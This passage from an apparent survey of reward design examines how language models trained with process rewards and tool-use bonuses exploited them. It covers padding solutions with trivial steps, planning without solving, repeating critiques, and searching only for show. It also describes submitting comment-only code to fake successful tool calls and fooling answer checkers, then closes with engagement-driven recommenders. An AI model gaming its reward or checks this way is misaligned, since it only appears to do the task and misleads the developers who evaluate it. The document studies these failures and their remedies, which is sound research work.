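Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which favours the twenty trivial steps by a wide margin. Averaging removes that advantage, but a model with three right steps and one wrong one can raise its average from 0.75 to 0.9 by splitting the right steps into nine, without correcting anything. Using the lowest rating as the reward prevents both problems, because adding a step can never raise it. Adding a step can still lower it, which gives the model some reason to write fewer steps.

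### Repeated trivial steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the MATH dataset. A scorer trained on automatic ratings rated each step of a solution, and they added the sum of its ratings to the reward for a right answer. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers, and its solutions grew longer and had more steps.

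One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which the scorer rated 0.98, and "Find known numbers", rated 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The scores added up to 146.42, so the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

The scorer gave some of the emptiest steps only 0.12 or 0.13, so it apparently detected their poor quality. But because the step scores were summed, even a poor step raised the total. Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step in the middle raised the total far above that of the original.

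The comparison run differed only in its reward, so this case is better evidence of cause than the bicycle or the boat. It is less clear that the reward went only to real steps towards the answer. Understanding the pattern is a real step, but the model was also rewarded for an emoji, and part of the total reward came from the scorer's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each rating and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the twenty trivial steps in the table would receive a total of −2 and the five good ones 0. *Delta* rewards differences between the ratings of neighbouring steps, so most of the ratings cancel out when summed over a solution, as they do in potential-based shaping. Both made training stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

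Setlur and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, arguing that a process reward should measure *progress*, the change in the chance of success from before a step to after it. Suppose a model with a 0.6 chance of solving a problem merely restates the question. It would earn 0.6 if the reward were its chance of success, but it earns nothing for progress because that chance has not changed. Rewarding progress in this way is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential, and Setlur and colleagues cite the 1999 work it is based on.

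The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If it is the model in training, the progress reward adds nothing, because standard algorithms already compute the same quantity from the final answers. A very strong model can succeed from almost any step, so its chance of success hardly differs between good and bad steps. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with a separate model of intermediate ability, and found that even one weaker than the model in training could work. In tests on Gemma 2 models, their method was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6 percent. Earlier automatic process rewards had raised it by only 1 to 2 percent.

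### Planning without solving

*Stop Summation* used a scorer trained on the human marks in PRM800K, so its ratings measured each step's correctness rather than its promise. Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems from MATH to train three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they used the sum of the ratings, training still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. When they used the minimum rating instead, with the same scorer, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and the average reached 49.3.

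They implemented the minimum by multiplying each rating r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1. A step rated −0.5 then has over a million times the weight of a step rated 0.9, so the worst step determines almost all of the reward.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which models exploited the scorer. In the first, the model planned a solution but did not carry it out. In one nine-step example, the first three steps set out the approach and the other six apply it. The ratings of the first three add up to 2.71. The other six include several negative ratings and lower the total to 2.54, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan. Rewarding the sum of the ratings made the three planning steps more likely and the other six less likely. Rewarding the minimum rating made all nine less likely, especially the first one that the scorer marked as wrong.

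The same formula had led Gao's model to write far too many steps. The two models probably behaved differently because of how their steps were rated. Gao's scorer gave even empty steps a positive rating, so every extra step increased the reward. Cheng's scorer could give negative ratings, so it was safer for the model to keep to plans, which are seldom wrong, than to attempt a calculation.

This failure meets all four requirements for a clear case of conflation. Planning is a real step towards a solution, and the sum rewarded it whether or not a solution followed. The model focused on planning and neglected solving, and training with a different formula but the same scorer avoided this failure.

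### Failures with other causes

The second failure came from the *baseline*. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with a baseline, which was an average over the others. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the baseline once per reasoning step. If two solutions each earn 0.5 in total and the baseline is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.4 and a ten-step solution gets −0.5. The model learned to write everything as one very long step. The researchers corrected the baseline and kept the process rewards.

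In the third failure, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its high ratings for these phrases did not account for the missing solution. The measure was faulty because these phrases are not steps towards solving a problem. The minimum may have made matters worse, because a one-phrase reply has no later steps to lower its rating. The failure appeared in every experiment that relied on the scorer alone. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, it began at training step 270. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

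A later collapse, at training step 365, also had little to do with rewarding extra reasoning steps. It happened to Qwen2.5-7B in a run that combined the minimum with a reward for right answers and doubled the process rewards. Up to training step 360, the automatic checker accepted no highly repetitive answers. It then accepted some long, repetitive ones, and training collapsed within five training steps. When the researchers gave such answers a reward of 0, the model began repeating itself in ways that their repetition test did not detect.

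Using the minimum still produced good results. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks. In the last column, the models received process rewards on every problem and a reward for correct answers on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Process rewards only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
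| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Models with process rewards also needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The scores look better than they might because Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each model saved during training, which leaves out any later failure, and because one benchmark, AMC23, accounts for almost all of the combined reward's five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The combined reward scored 82.5 against 60.0 on AMC23, but its lead on the other four benchmarks averages 0.6 points. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are spread more evenly, with scores rising by 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks.

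### Rising reward and repetitive text

The repetition that Gao and colleagues found in a small model also occurs in a larger one. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with several scorers and no reward for right answers. With two existing kinds of scorer, one that classifies each step as right or wrong and one that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while the model's text became almost entirely repetitive and its accuracy fell.

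Their own scorer estimates h, the probability that a step makes the first fatal mistake, given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h). This is 0 for a step that carries no risk and negative for any other, so a model cannot gain by adding steps. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to

log(1 − h₁) + log(1 − h₂) + … + log(1 − hₙ) = log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)]

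The product in brackets is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the solution is right. The rewards for the steps therefore add up to the scorer's final estimate, and padding the solution does not increase the total.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, but the 1999 guarantee that such shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward does not apply, because these runs had no original reward. The results depended entirely on how accurate the scorer's final estimate was.

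The scorer seems to have been accurate enough. The model did not become repetitive, and its scores on six benchmarks average 48.5, compared with 36.9 with the ordinary step classifier, 42.2 with Cheng's minimum and 43.7 with a reward for right answers only. These results support the advice of Setlur and colleagues to reward changes in the chance of success. However, the new method also changed how the scorer learned, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the formula.

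### More steps or fewer

Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding the average step score failed much as expected from the arithmetic. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, using a scorer that explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version of the reward, the verdict counted for 60 percent and the share of correct steps for 40 percent. With this reward, the model began to break simple additions into several steps. On one problem, it used 19 reasoning steps at training step 80 and 39 by training step 270. This version produced the least accurate model of the four they compared.

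The incentive is small, but the training algorithm can magnify it enough to do this. Going from three right steps out of four to nine out of ten raises the reward by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, compared with 0.6 for a favourable verdict. The algorithm compares sixteen solutions to the same problem and divides each one's lead over the average reward by the spread of the rewards. If all sixteen get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps. Dividing by that small spread makes a lead of 0.06 count for as much as a right answer does on other problems.

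Another version had the opposite effect. Each correct step earned 1/K, where K was the number of steps in the solution, and the model learned to pack whole solutions into one step. Ten correct steps and a single correct step both earn 1 in total, but the algorithm subtracted an average from each step's reward before adding the rewards up. If that average is 0.1, the one-step solution is left with 0.9 and the ten-step solution with 0. The baseline that Cheng and colleagues corrected had the same fault. The scorer also contributed, because it usually marked the first part of the merged step as correct.

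Rahman and colleagues also describe a failure that did not depend on rewarding steps. Some models attempted the assigned problem and then added a different one that they could solve, and the scorer gave full marks for the second problem. Accuracy fell to nearly zero. Format rules, such as allowing only one final answer, prevented this failure.

Length can also distort the ratings: *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that found a strong length bias in process reward models. Some developers reward length on purpose to encourage fuller reasoning, but this measure is also faulty because length is at most a sign of careful reasoning. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that models rewarded for length while answering questions about charts sometimes exploited the reward early on and never recovered. The researchers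 now phase in the reward gradually.

### Repeated critiques

Similar behaviour occurs outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two replies, write a critique and choose the better reply. Rewarding only the choice teaches a model little about writing critiques, because it can guess right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same points as a human judge's.

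At first they measured *recall*, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Extra points can never lower recall, so the model learned to make a large number of them. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse. They then switched to a measure that also includes *precision*, the share of the model's own points that match the human's. Late in longer runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

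Repeating points may have worked for the same reason as splitting steps. If one of a model's two points matches the human's, its precision is 0.5. Repeating the matching point eight more times raises that to 0.9, if the measure counts each repeat. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the model that compares the critiques to check for repeats first. They give no figures for either failure, so it is hard to say how severe the failures were.

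### Where process rewards helped

Wang and colleagues also found that process rewards helped. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without them, keeping everything else the same, and the model with process rewards did better on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports average scores of 0.648 with process rewards and 0.616 without, but the seven scores with process rewards average 0.634, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.

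The model earns the reward for a good critique only if it also chooses the right reply. When the researchers removed this condition, the average fell to 0.628. The condition did not prevent the repeated critiques, because a model that chooses correctly can still earn more by repeating itself.

Rahman and colleagues got good results using only the scorer's verdict on the whole solution as the reward. Their model averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained on right answers. Examining individual steps still seems to have helped the scorer, even though the model got no separate reward for each step. A scorer that judged only the final answer did much worse on the three benchmarks where they compared the two, with 33.5 percent against 41.1.

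They scored slightly higher still, 44.0 percent on the same three benchmarks, by using the step judgements to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. The algorithm reinforced only the correct steps in successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps in failed ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, this method also led the model to write more and more of them. The scorer found few mistakes in very long solutions, so the algorithm reinforced nearly all the steps in a successful one.

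*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step ratings only to compare right solutions with other right ones, and wrong solutions with other wrong ones. The paper warns that process rewards used as absolute values can reinforce fluent mistakes. Across five sets of mathematics problems, its method consistently beat training that rewarded only correct answers. *VeriGate* (2026) shares this concern, but assumes step ratings are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of checked answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, warns that process rewards can produce needlessly long reasoning unless combined with a constraint on the whole solution.

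Scorers have also become much better at finding mistakes. In ProcessBench, a standard test, they must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Cheng's scorer got 57.5 out of 100 and Rahman's best one got 67.5. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with only 4 billion parameters reached 85.2. Its training used no process rewards, only a reward for correctly judging whether the final answer was right.

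A scorer this accurate may be less likely to reward an empty phrase, but ProcessBench does not test that, because its solutions come from ordinary models rather than models that have learned to exploit a scorer. A model could also exploit a sum of step scores even if the scorer never made a mistake. Restating the question is a correct step, so the scorer could rate it highly, and the model could raise its total by restating the question repeatedly.

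## Language-model agents paid for searching and using tools

Language models can also use tools. A search agent writes a query between special markers, a program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model reads them before it searches again or answers. Other agents similarly run code or enlarge part of an image. These tool calls are a means to a well-founded answer, so a developer who rewards the calls themselves risks training an agent that makes calls instead of answering well.

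### Why developers reward the means

As with mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers gives a model little to learn from early in training. Search makes this harder because a model that gets the markers wrong receives no results.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested two extra rewards in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1, an open search agent that was rewarded only for right answers. One of the extra rewards was for using the correct format. A right answer earned 1 in the correct format and 1 − λ in the wrong format, and a wrong answer in the correct format earned λ. With λ = 0.2, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model that had not yet learned to follow instructions rose from 30.3 to 38.9 percent across seven sets of questions. Models that already followed instructions gained less, and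 some got worse.

The researchers warn that the model can overfit to the format if λ is too large. With λ above 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format would earn more than a right answer in the wrong format.

The other reward was for finding the right document. An agent that answered wrongly earned an extra 0.1 if the correct answer appeared in its search results. This rewards a real step towards the answer, but only when the agent answers wrongly, so it meets requirements (a) and (b) for conflation. The table shows average accuracy under two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

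| Model and algorithm | Without the retrieval reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The reward made little difference in three of the four cases and coincided with a clear loss in the other. The agent could collect the 0.1 only once, so it had no reason to stop before answering. The larger model earned 0.5 in total for finding the right document but answering wrongly, and 1 for a right answer.

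Jin and colleagues conclude that the retrieval reward is unnecessary because rewarding the answer already teaches the agent to write good queries. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which the agent learned to stop searching when the search engine returned random text during training.

### A search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

Verma (2026) reports a more worrying case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a sum of five terms. One term rewarded the agent for how closely its answer's words matched the correct answer, and another for how well they matched the retrieved passages, which Verma calls *grounding*. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls.

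At training step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 percent of questions. By step 1,000, its reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 percent. Its grounding score was about 88 percent, and it made about one search per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as the outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

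Verma says that the agent learned to "search a lot" and produce answers that looked grounded. The figures support only the claim about answers that looked grounded. An agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the results can earn the grounding reward without answering correctly, and it avoids most of the penalty for searching. If the penalty is 0.1 per search, a second search that raises the expected answer score by 0.08 lowers the total reward even though it improves the answer.

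The fall in accuracy therefore has at least two possible causes. One is the grounding reward, which the agent received whether or not its answer was right. This is close to conflation, since basing an answer on evidence is a step towards getting it right, although matching words is a crude measure of grounding. The other is the search penalty, which is a different fault because it discourages a useful step. Verma tried to test the terms separately, but the run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250.

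### Making the bonus depend on the answer

Verma's fix was to count the extra terms only to the extent that the answer is right. To see the effect with a simpler reward, suppose a right answer earns 1 and each search earns 0.2, for up to five searches.

| What the agent does | Bonus always paid | Bonus paid only for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no searches | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, five searches | 1 | 0 |
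| Right answer, no searches | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, five searches | 2 | 2 |

If an agent gets the search bonus whether or not its answer is right, a wrong answer after five searches gets the same reward as a right answer with none. Searching five times and answering correctly still gets the most reward. But searching five times is much easier to learn than answering hard questions, so the agent may learn only to search. Giving the bonus only for right answers makes a right answer without searches score higher than a wrong answer with five.

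Giving the search bonus only for correct answers does not prevent needless searches. An agent that already knows the answer can still double its reward by searching five times first. The searches may also make its answers worse. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time from memory, but only 50 percent of the time after reading five misleading pages. Its average reward is 0.9 from memory and 0.5 × 2 = 1 after searching, so the reward favours the less accurate policy.

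When the agent gets a bonus only for right answers, the size of the bonus limits how much accuracy it can give up and still gain reward. If a right answer earns 1 plus at most b in bonuses, searching for the full bonus increases expected reward only when accuracy with searching is more than 1/(1 + b) times accuracy without it. The agent can gain by giving up almost half its right answers with b = 1, but at most about 9 percent of them with b = 0.1. An unconditional bonus of 1 makes up for losing every right answer.

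Verma's version is more gradual. If F is the answer score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

F + F·σ(F)·(grounding − penalties)

where σ is the same function as in the preference formula. The factor F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect one. A completely wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being grounded, but a half-right one still earns part of the bonus.

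The same factor also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that makes ten useless searches and then answers wrongly loses nothing for them, so the reward no longer discourages waste on questions the agent cannot answer. Verma acknowledges that if almost every answer scores 0, the extra terms almost never count and the agent again has little to learn from.

### How far to trust these runs

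Verma reports that the change stopped the reward hacking, and that an otherwise similar agent trained on the plain sum did worse. This comparison is useful because it changes how the terms combine, but the evidence is limited to one author and one small model, and the comparisons seem to rest on single runs. Verma calculates that reliably showing a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 16 runs of each.

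The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma had not resolved the discrepancy. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent that revealed the problem. The size of the fall is therefore doubtful, though the fall itself may well be real, since the same evaluation procedure could have produced both of its figures.

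The agent trained with the repaired reward was not especially accurate either. In Verma's main comparison, it averaged 28.2 percent on six benchmarks, while the published 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged 33.9 percent. Search-R1 trained on much larger batches, so the gap doesn't show that the extra rewards hurt accuracy, but it gives no sign that they were needed.

### A controlled test with images

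Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison of conditional and unconditional bonuses in *DeepEyes*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and gave it a tool for zooming in on part of the image. One version received no bonus for zooming, another received a bonus whether or not its answer was right, and a third received a bonus only if its answer was right. The conditional bonus was given at most once per attempt, however often the model zoomed.

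The table gives accuracy on three tests that require finding small details in large images. It also includes results for the model before training and for a version trained on the same data to reason only in text.

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Unconditional bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Conditional bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
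| Text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without a bonus, the agent soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, which was paid regardless of the answer, it kept zooming a minimal amount, and with the conditional one it gradually zoomed more. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding actions alone is not enough. The conditional bonus gave the best results, but it beat the unconditional one by only 0.8 to 3 points, and both did far better than no bonus on the two HR-Bench tests.

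However, not zooming cannot fully explain why the version without a bonus scored only 53.4 on the 4K test. The text-only version could not zoom at all and still scored 75.4, as high as the agent with the conditional bonus. Something else probably went wrong in the run without a bonus. Zooming seems to have helped more on the 8K test, where details are harder to see.

*Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar advantage for conditional rewards in rewarding intermediate answers instead of tool calls. Rewarding the intermediate answers directly gave lower accuracy than not rewarding them.

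### What a conditional bonus leaves in place

Later experiments with image tools show the needless calls expected from the arithmetic. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a DeepEyes-style bonus raised the share of attempts that used a tool from about 20 percent to 100 percent, but accuracy improved only slightly. One pointless call before a right answer gets the same bonus as a useful one. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of bonus gives the agent no guidance on which tools to use or how to combine them.

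Some of the extra tool calls lower accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward for right answers that used a cropping tool. Compared with training on answers alone, the bonus increased both the gains and the losses in accuracy from calling the tool. The researchers conclude that it mainly made the agent rely on the tool more, without making it better at choosing when to use it.

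A conditional bonus also depends on how accurately the answer is checked. *VTool-R1* (2025) reports that when a reward was added for tool use that led to a right answer, the model began to exploit the program that checked its answers. The bonus increased the reward for fooling the checker. A condition that relies on the same faulty checker cannot fix this problem.

An agent can also fake the call itself. *CodeDance* (2025) describes an agent that earned a reward for every successful call to a program that runs code. The agent sometimes submitted code made up entirely of comments, which a computer ignores, so the code ran without an error and the call counted as a success. The agent had taken no real step towards the answer, so this case fails requirement (a), as the flipped block did. Requiring the code to compute something would have removed this trick, but the agent could then have earned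 the same reward for calculations irrelevant to the question.

Developers can also discourage tool use by accident. In *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions about images received full marks for tool use when it made no calls, and it stopped using tools. The developers changed the score to 0 for no calls and full marks for one call, with the score falling for each further call, and added a bonus for using at least one tool. The model started using tools again. Lowering the score after the first call also avoided the incentive to make more calls that a bonus for each call would have created.

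### Too many searches without a reward for searching

An agent can search too much without being rewarded for searching. Verma's clearest account of tool-call spamming is about a version of the search agent that was rewarded only for how well its answers matched the correct ones. It made many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The book doesn't report how many searches the agent made in this run.

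Verma suggests that an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches rises unless the reward penalizes them. This is plausible, but it describes a missing penalty rather than conflation, because the agent received no reward for the searches themselves. The image agent in *DeepEyes* had no bonus for zooming and stopped using its tool altogether, so rewarding only the answer does not determine how much an agent uses its tools.

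### Calls whose results go unused

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, which they call *tool-call hacking*, in agents that research a question over many steps using several sources. Such an agent may come to rely on one tool for nearly everything, or it may call a tool and then ignore the result in its reasoning.

The evidence for the first pattern comes from DeepResearcher, an existing agent that could search the web and open pages. After Ma and colleagues retrained it with an additional source, 94.6 percent of its calls were web searches and only 3.2 percent opened a page. The retrained agent scored 2 to 3 points lower than the original on five of seven sets of questions and slightly higher on the other two.

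Heavy use of one tool does not prove that the agent ignores the results, since web search may be the most useful source. Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the structure of a tool's reply but replacing everything in it with the word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it needed. The agent trained with their method noted that nothing relevant had come back and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they show one example and give no rates.

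In their introduction, the researchers attribute the behaviour to training that mainly rewards "the act of calling tools". But the reward they define for these agents has only two parts, one for correct format and one for a right answer. The format part rewards a valid tool call, which is a means, whether or not the answer is right. However, a second call adds no further reward, and the researchers did not train an agent without the format reward to see whether the behaviour would disappear.

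The problem is therefore better described as a weak check on the answer than as conflation. The developers want an answer that rests on evidence, but the reward depends only on whether the answer matches the correct one. An agent can earn it by recalling the right answer from memory and adding a few searches for show. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes the same point more generally, predicting that checking final answers will encourage guessing and misuse of tools.

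### Rewarding the use of evidence

To fix this, Ma and colleagues altered the evidence during training. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the documents it used. The training program then replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and rewards the agent by how far its probability of saying "helpful" falls. For example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6. If the agent said the result was unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.

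This tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence, but an agent could judge documents well and still answer from memory. A separate reward is therefore based on another model's judgment of whether the cited documents support the answer. As the agent becomes more accurate, the training gradually replaces this reward with one for correctness.

The agent's reward is the average of three scores: one for valid citations, one for sensitivity to altered evidence and one for the answer. Late in training, a wrong answer with perfect citations and a sensitivity score of 0.6 would receive about (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53. A right answer given without any tool call would receive at most 0.33. This reward gives more credit for a means than the previous reward did, and it gives that credit whether or not the answer is right.

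It nevertheless seems to have worked. Graded by another language model, the agent averaged 67.4 percent across the seven sets of questions, compared with 60.2 for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool in a test on biomedical questions also lowered the agent's score less, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The citation score is an average over steps, so citing more often does not raise it, and a correct answer with good citations still gets the highest reward. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the agent was first trained on examples of good research written by GPT-5. However, training on those examples alone produced a much weaker agent.

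### Software agents that looked busy

Verma's other programme trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. When the only reward was for passing tests, the model almost never succeeded, and within about 30 training steps its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens. Verma later added rewards for signs of activity, such as running commands, producing output and changing the code. These rewards, together with changes to the training algorithm, kept the model working. In the final version, training stayed stable for 146 steps on about 280 bugs, but only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test.

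Verma concludes that the model learned to make more edits and run more tests without repairing anything. If so, the rewards resemble conflation, since changing the code is a step towards fixing a bug. But the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, and it should have risen if the model had learned to exploit the rewards for activity.

The run without those rewards failed even more completely, so the rewards are unlikely to have prevented the model from repairing bugs. Verma also argues that the model could not fix bugs across a whole codebase often enough to learn from its successes. In this respect, the case resembles the robot arms that learned to grasp a brick and got no further. It meets neither (c) nor (d), because there is no evidence that the agent gave up repairs it could otherwise have made.

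From these failures Verma draws advice for agents that carry out long tasks on websites. The advice includes the form-filling agent that never submits, which is a warning about what such a reward would do and not a result from a training run. Verma recommends three kinds of reward:

- Penalties for unsafe actions, malformed calls and repeated actions should always apply.
- Rewards for progress should depend on a check of the website itself, for example that a field contains the correct value, and not on the agent having clicked on it.
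- Bonuses for efficiency should wait until the agent has succeeded or made verified progress.

Always applying the penalties would fix the flaw in the search agent's reward, which cancelled the penalty for useless searches when the answer was wrong. The check on progress would stop an agent from faking a step, but not from completing real steps and leaving the task unfinished. Under Verma's proposal, such an agent could also collect the efficiency bonuses, because verified progress unlocks them.

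## Evidence from products in use

Nearly all the agents described so far worked in simulations, games or research runs. Evidence from products is scarcer and varies in strength. Some developers measured how a reward affected live users, others described an agent's behaviour without publishing data on the outcome, and some cases are hypothetical.

Most of the measurements come from recommendation systems. Clicks and watch time are steps towards satisfying users, but people also click on things that disappoint them. Many recommenders only predict the next click, so their failures are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

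### Watch time on YouTube

YouTube has used reinforcement learning to help choose videos. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such system, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019. It was one of many programs that nominated videos for a separate model to rank. It counted rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, and its developers judged it mainly by watch time.

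The developers used A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to a new version and others to the old one. One change to the learning method raised watch time by 0.85 percent but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 percent. An earlier change had raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent with no significant effect on watch time. Even two measures of engagement can move in opposite directions, and neither measures whether people were glad they had watched. The developers reported no safeguards for quality.

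YouTube's usual ranking model scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. In a later test, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) replaced that score with an estimate of total engagement over future visits and kept the same inputs and network design. Over three weeks, users who received the new recommendations spent more time engaged per session. The test did not measure satisfaction. If engagement and satisfaction diverge, a far-sighted recommender may have more opportunity to exploit the difference, as a far-sighted agent does in CoastRunners.

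### Adding satisfaction to the reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a large, unnamed commercial platform to test what happens when satisfaction is part of the reward. In more than two million interactions with survey answers, people who had finished a similar share of an item often rated it quite differently.

Only about 2 percent of people answer these surveys, so the researchers trained a network to predict whether a user would give an item four or five stars out of five. They multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted probability, and set the reward to zero if that probability was below 0.75.

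Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched. A 10-minute video with a 0.9 chance of satisfying the user earns a reward of 9, while a 20-minute video with a 0.6 chance earns nothing because its probability is below the cut-off. If the reward were engagement alone, the longer video would earn twice as much as the shorter one. Multiplying engagement by the probability without the cut-off would still favour the longer video, by 12 to 9. In the live tests, that simpler version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement.

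The main test ran for over a month and compared the new reward, including the cut-off, with the engagement-only reward in the same kind of agent.

| Measure | Change with satisfaction in the reward |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
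| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

The first two rows depend on another model's predictions of satisfaction, because so few people answer surveys. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are a useful check, since the researchers did not use them to train the satisfaction network.

This experiment comes close to meeting the four requirements for a clear case of conflation. Engaging with an item is a step towards being satisfied by it, the old agent was rewarded for engagement whether or not the user was satisfied, and the experiment varied the reward. It is less clear that the old agent pursued engagement at the expense of satisfaction, because Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report total engagement. The harm was also mild. Most interactions had a predicted satisfaction score above 0.5 under either reward, and the agent only nominated items for another model to rank.

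### Return visits and lasting habits

Some developers want users to keep coming back, but this is difficult to reward directly. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a large platform and found that only about 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors five months later. Because this change is so rare and delayed, it gives little information about any single recommendation.

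The researchers therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicted more frequent visits. They chose two signals, the variety of topics a user consumed and how soon the user returned to the homepage. For variety, they multiplied the engagement reward by exp(5d), where d is the change in the entropy of the user's topics. Entropy rises as consumption spreads more evenly over more topics. An item that raised entropy by 0.02 would earn about 11 percent more reward, and one that lowered it by 0.02 would earn about 10 percent less.

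In a separate test, an item earned 11 times its usual reward if the user came back to the homepage within a set time and found something else to watch or read at length. Both rewards led people to visit more often. The earlier reward also improved a general measure of enjoyment, and this one increased the number of satisfied consumptions. Rewarding a well-chosen means helped in these tests, but frequent visits are an imperfect measure of a good experience because people can return out of habit.

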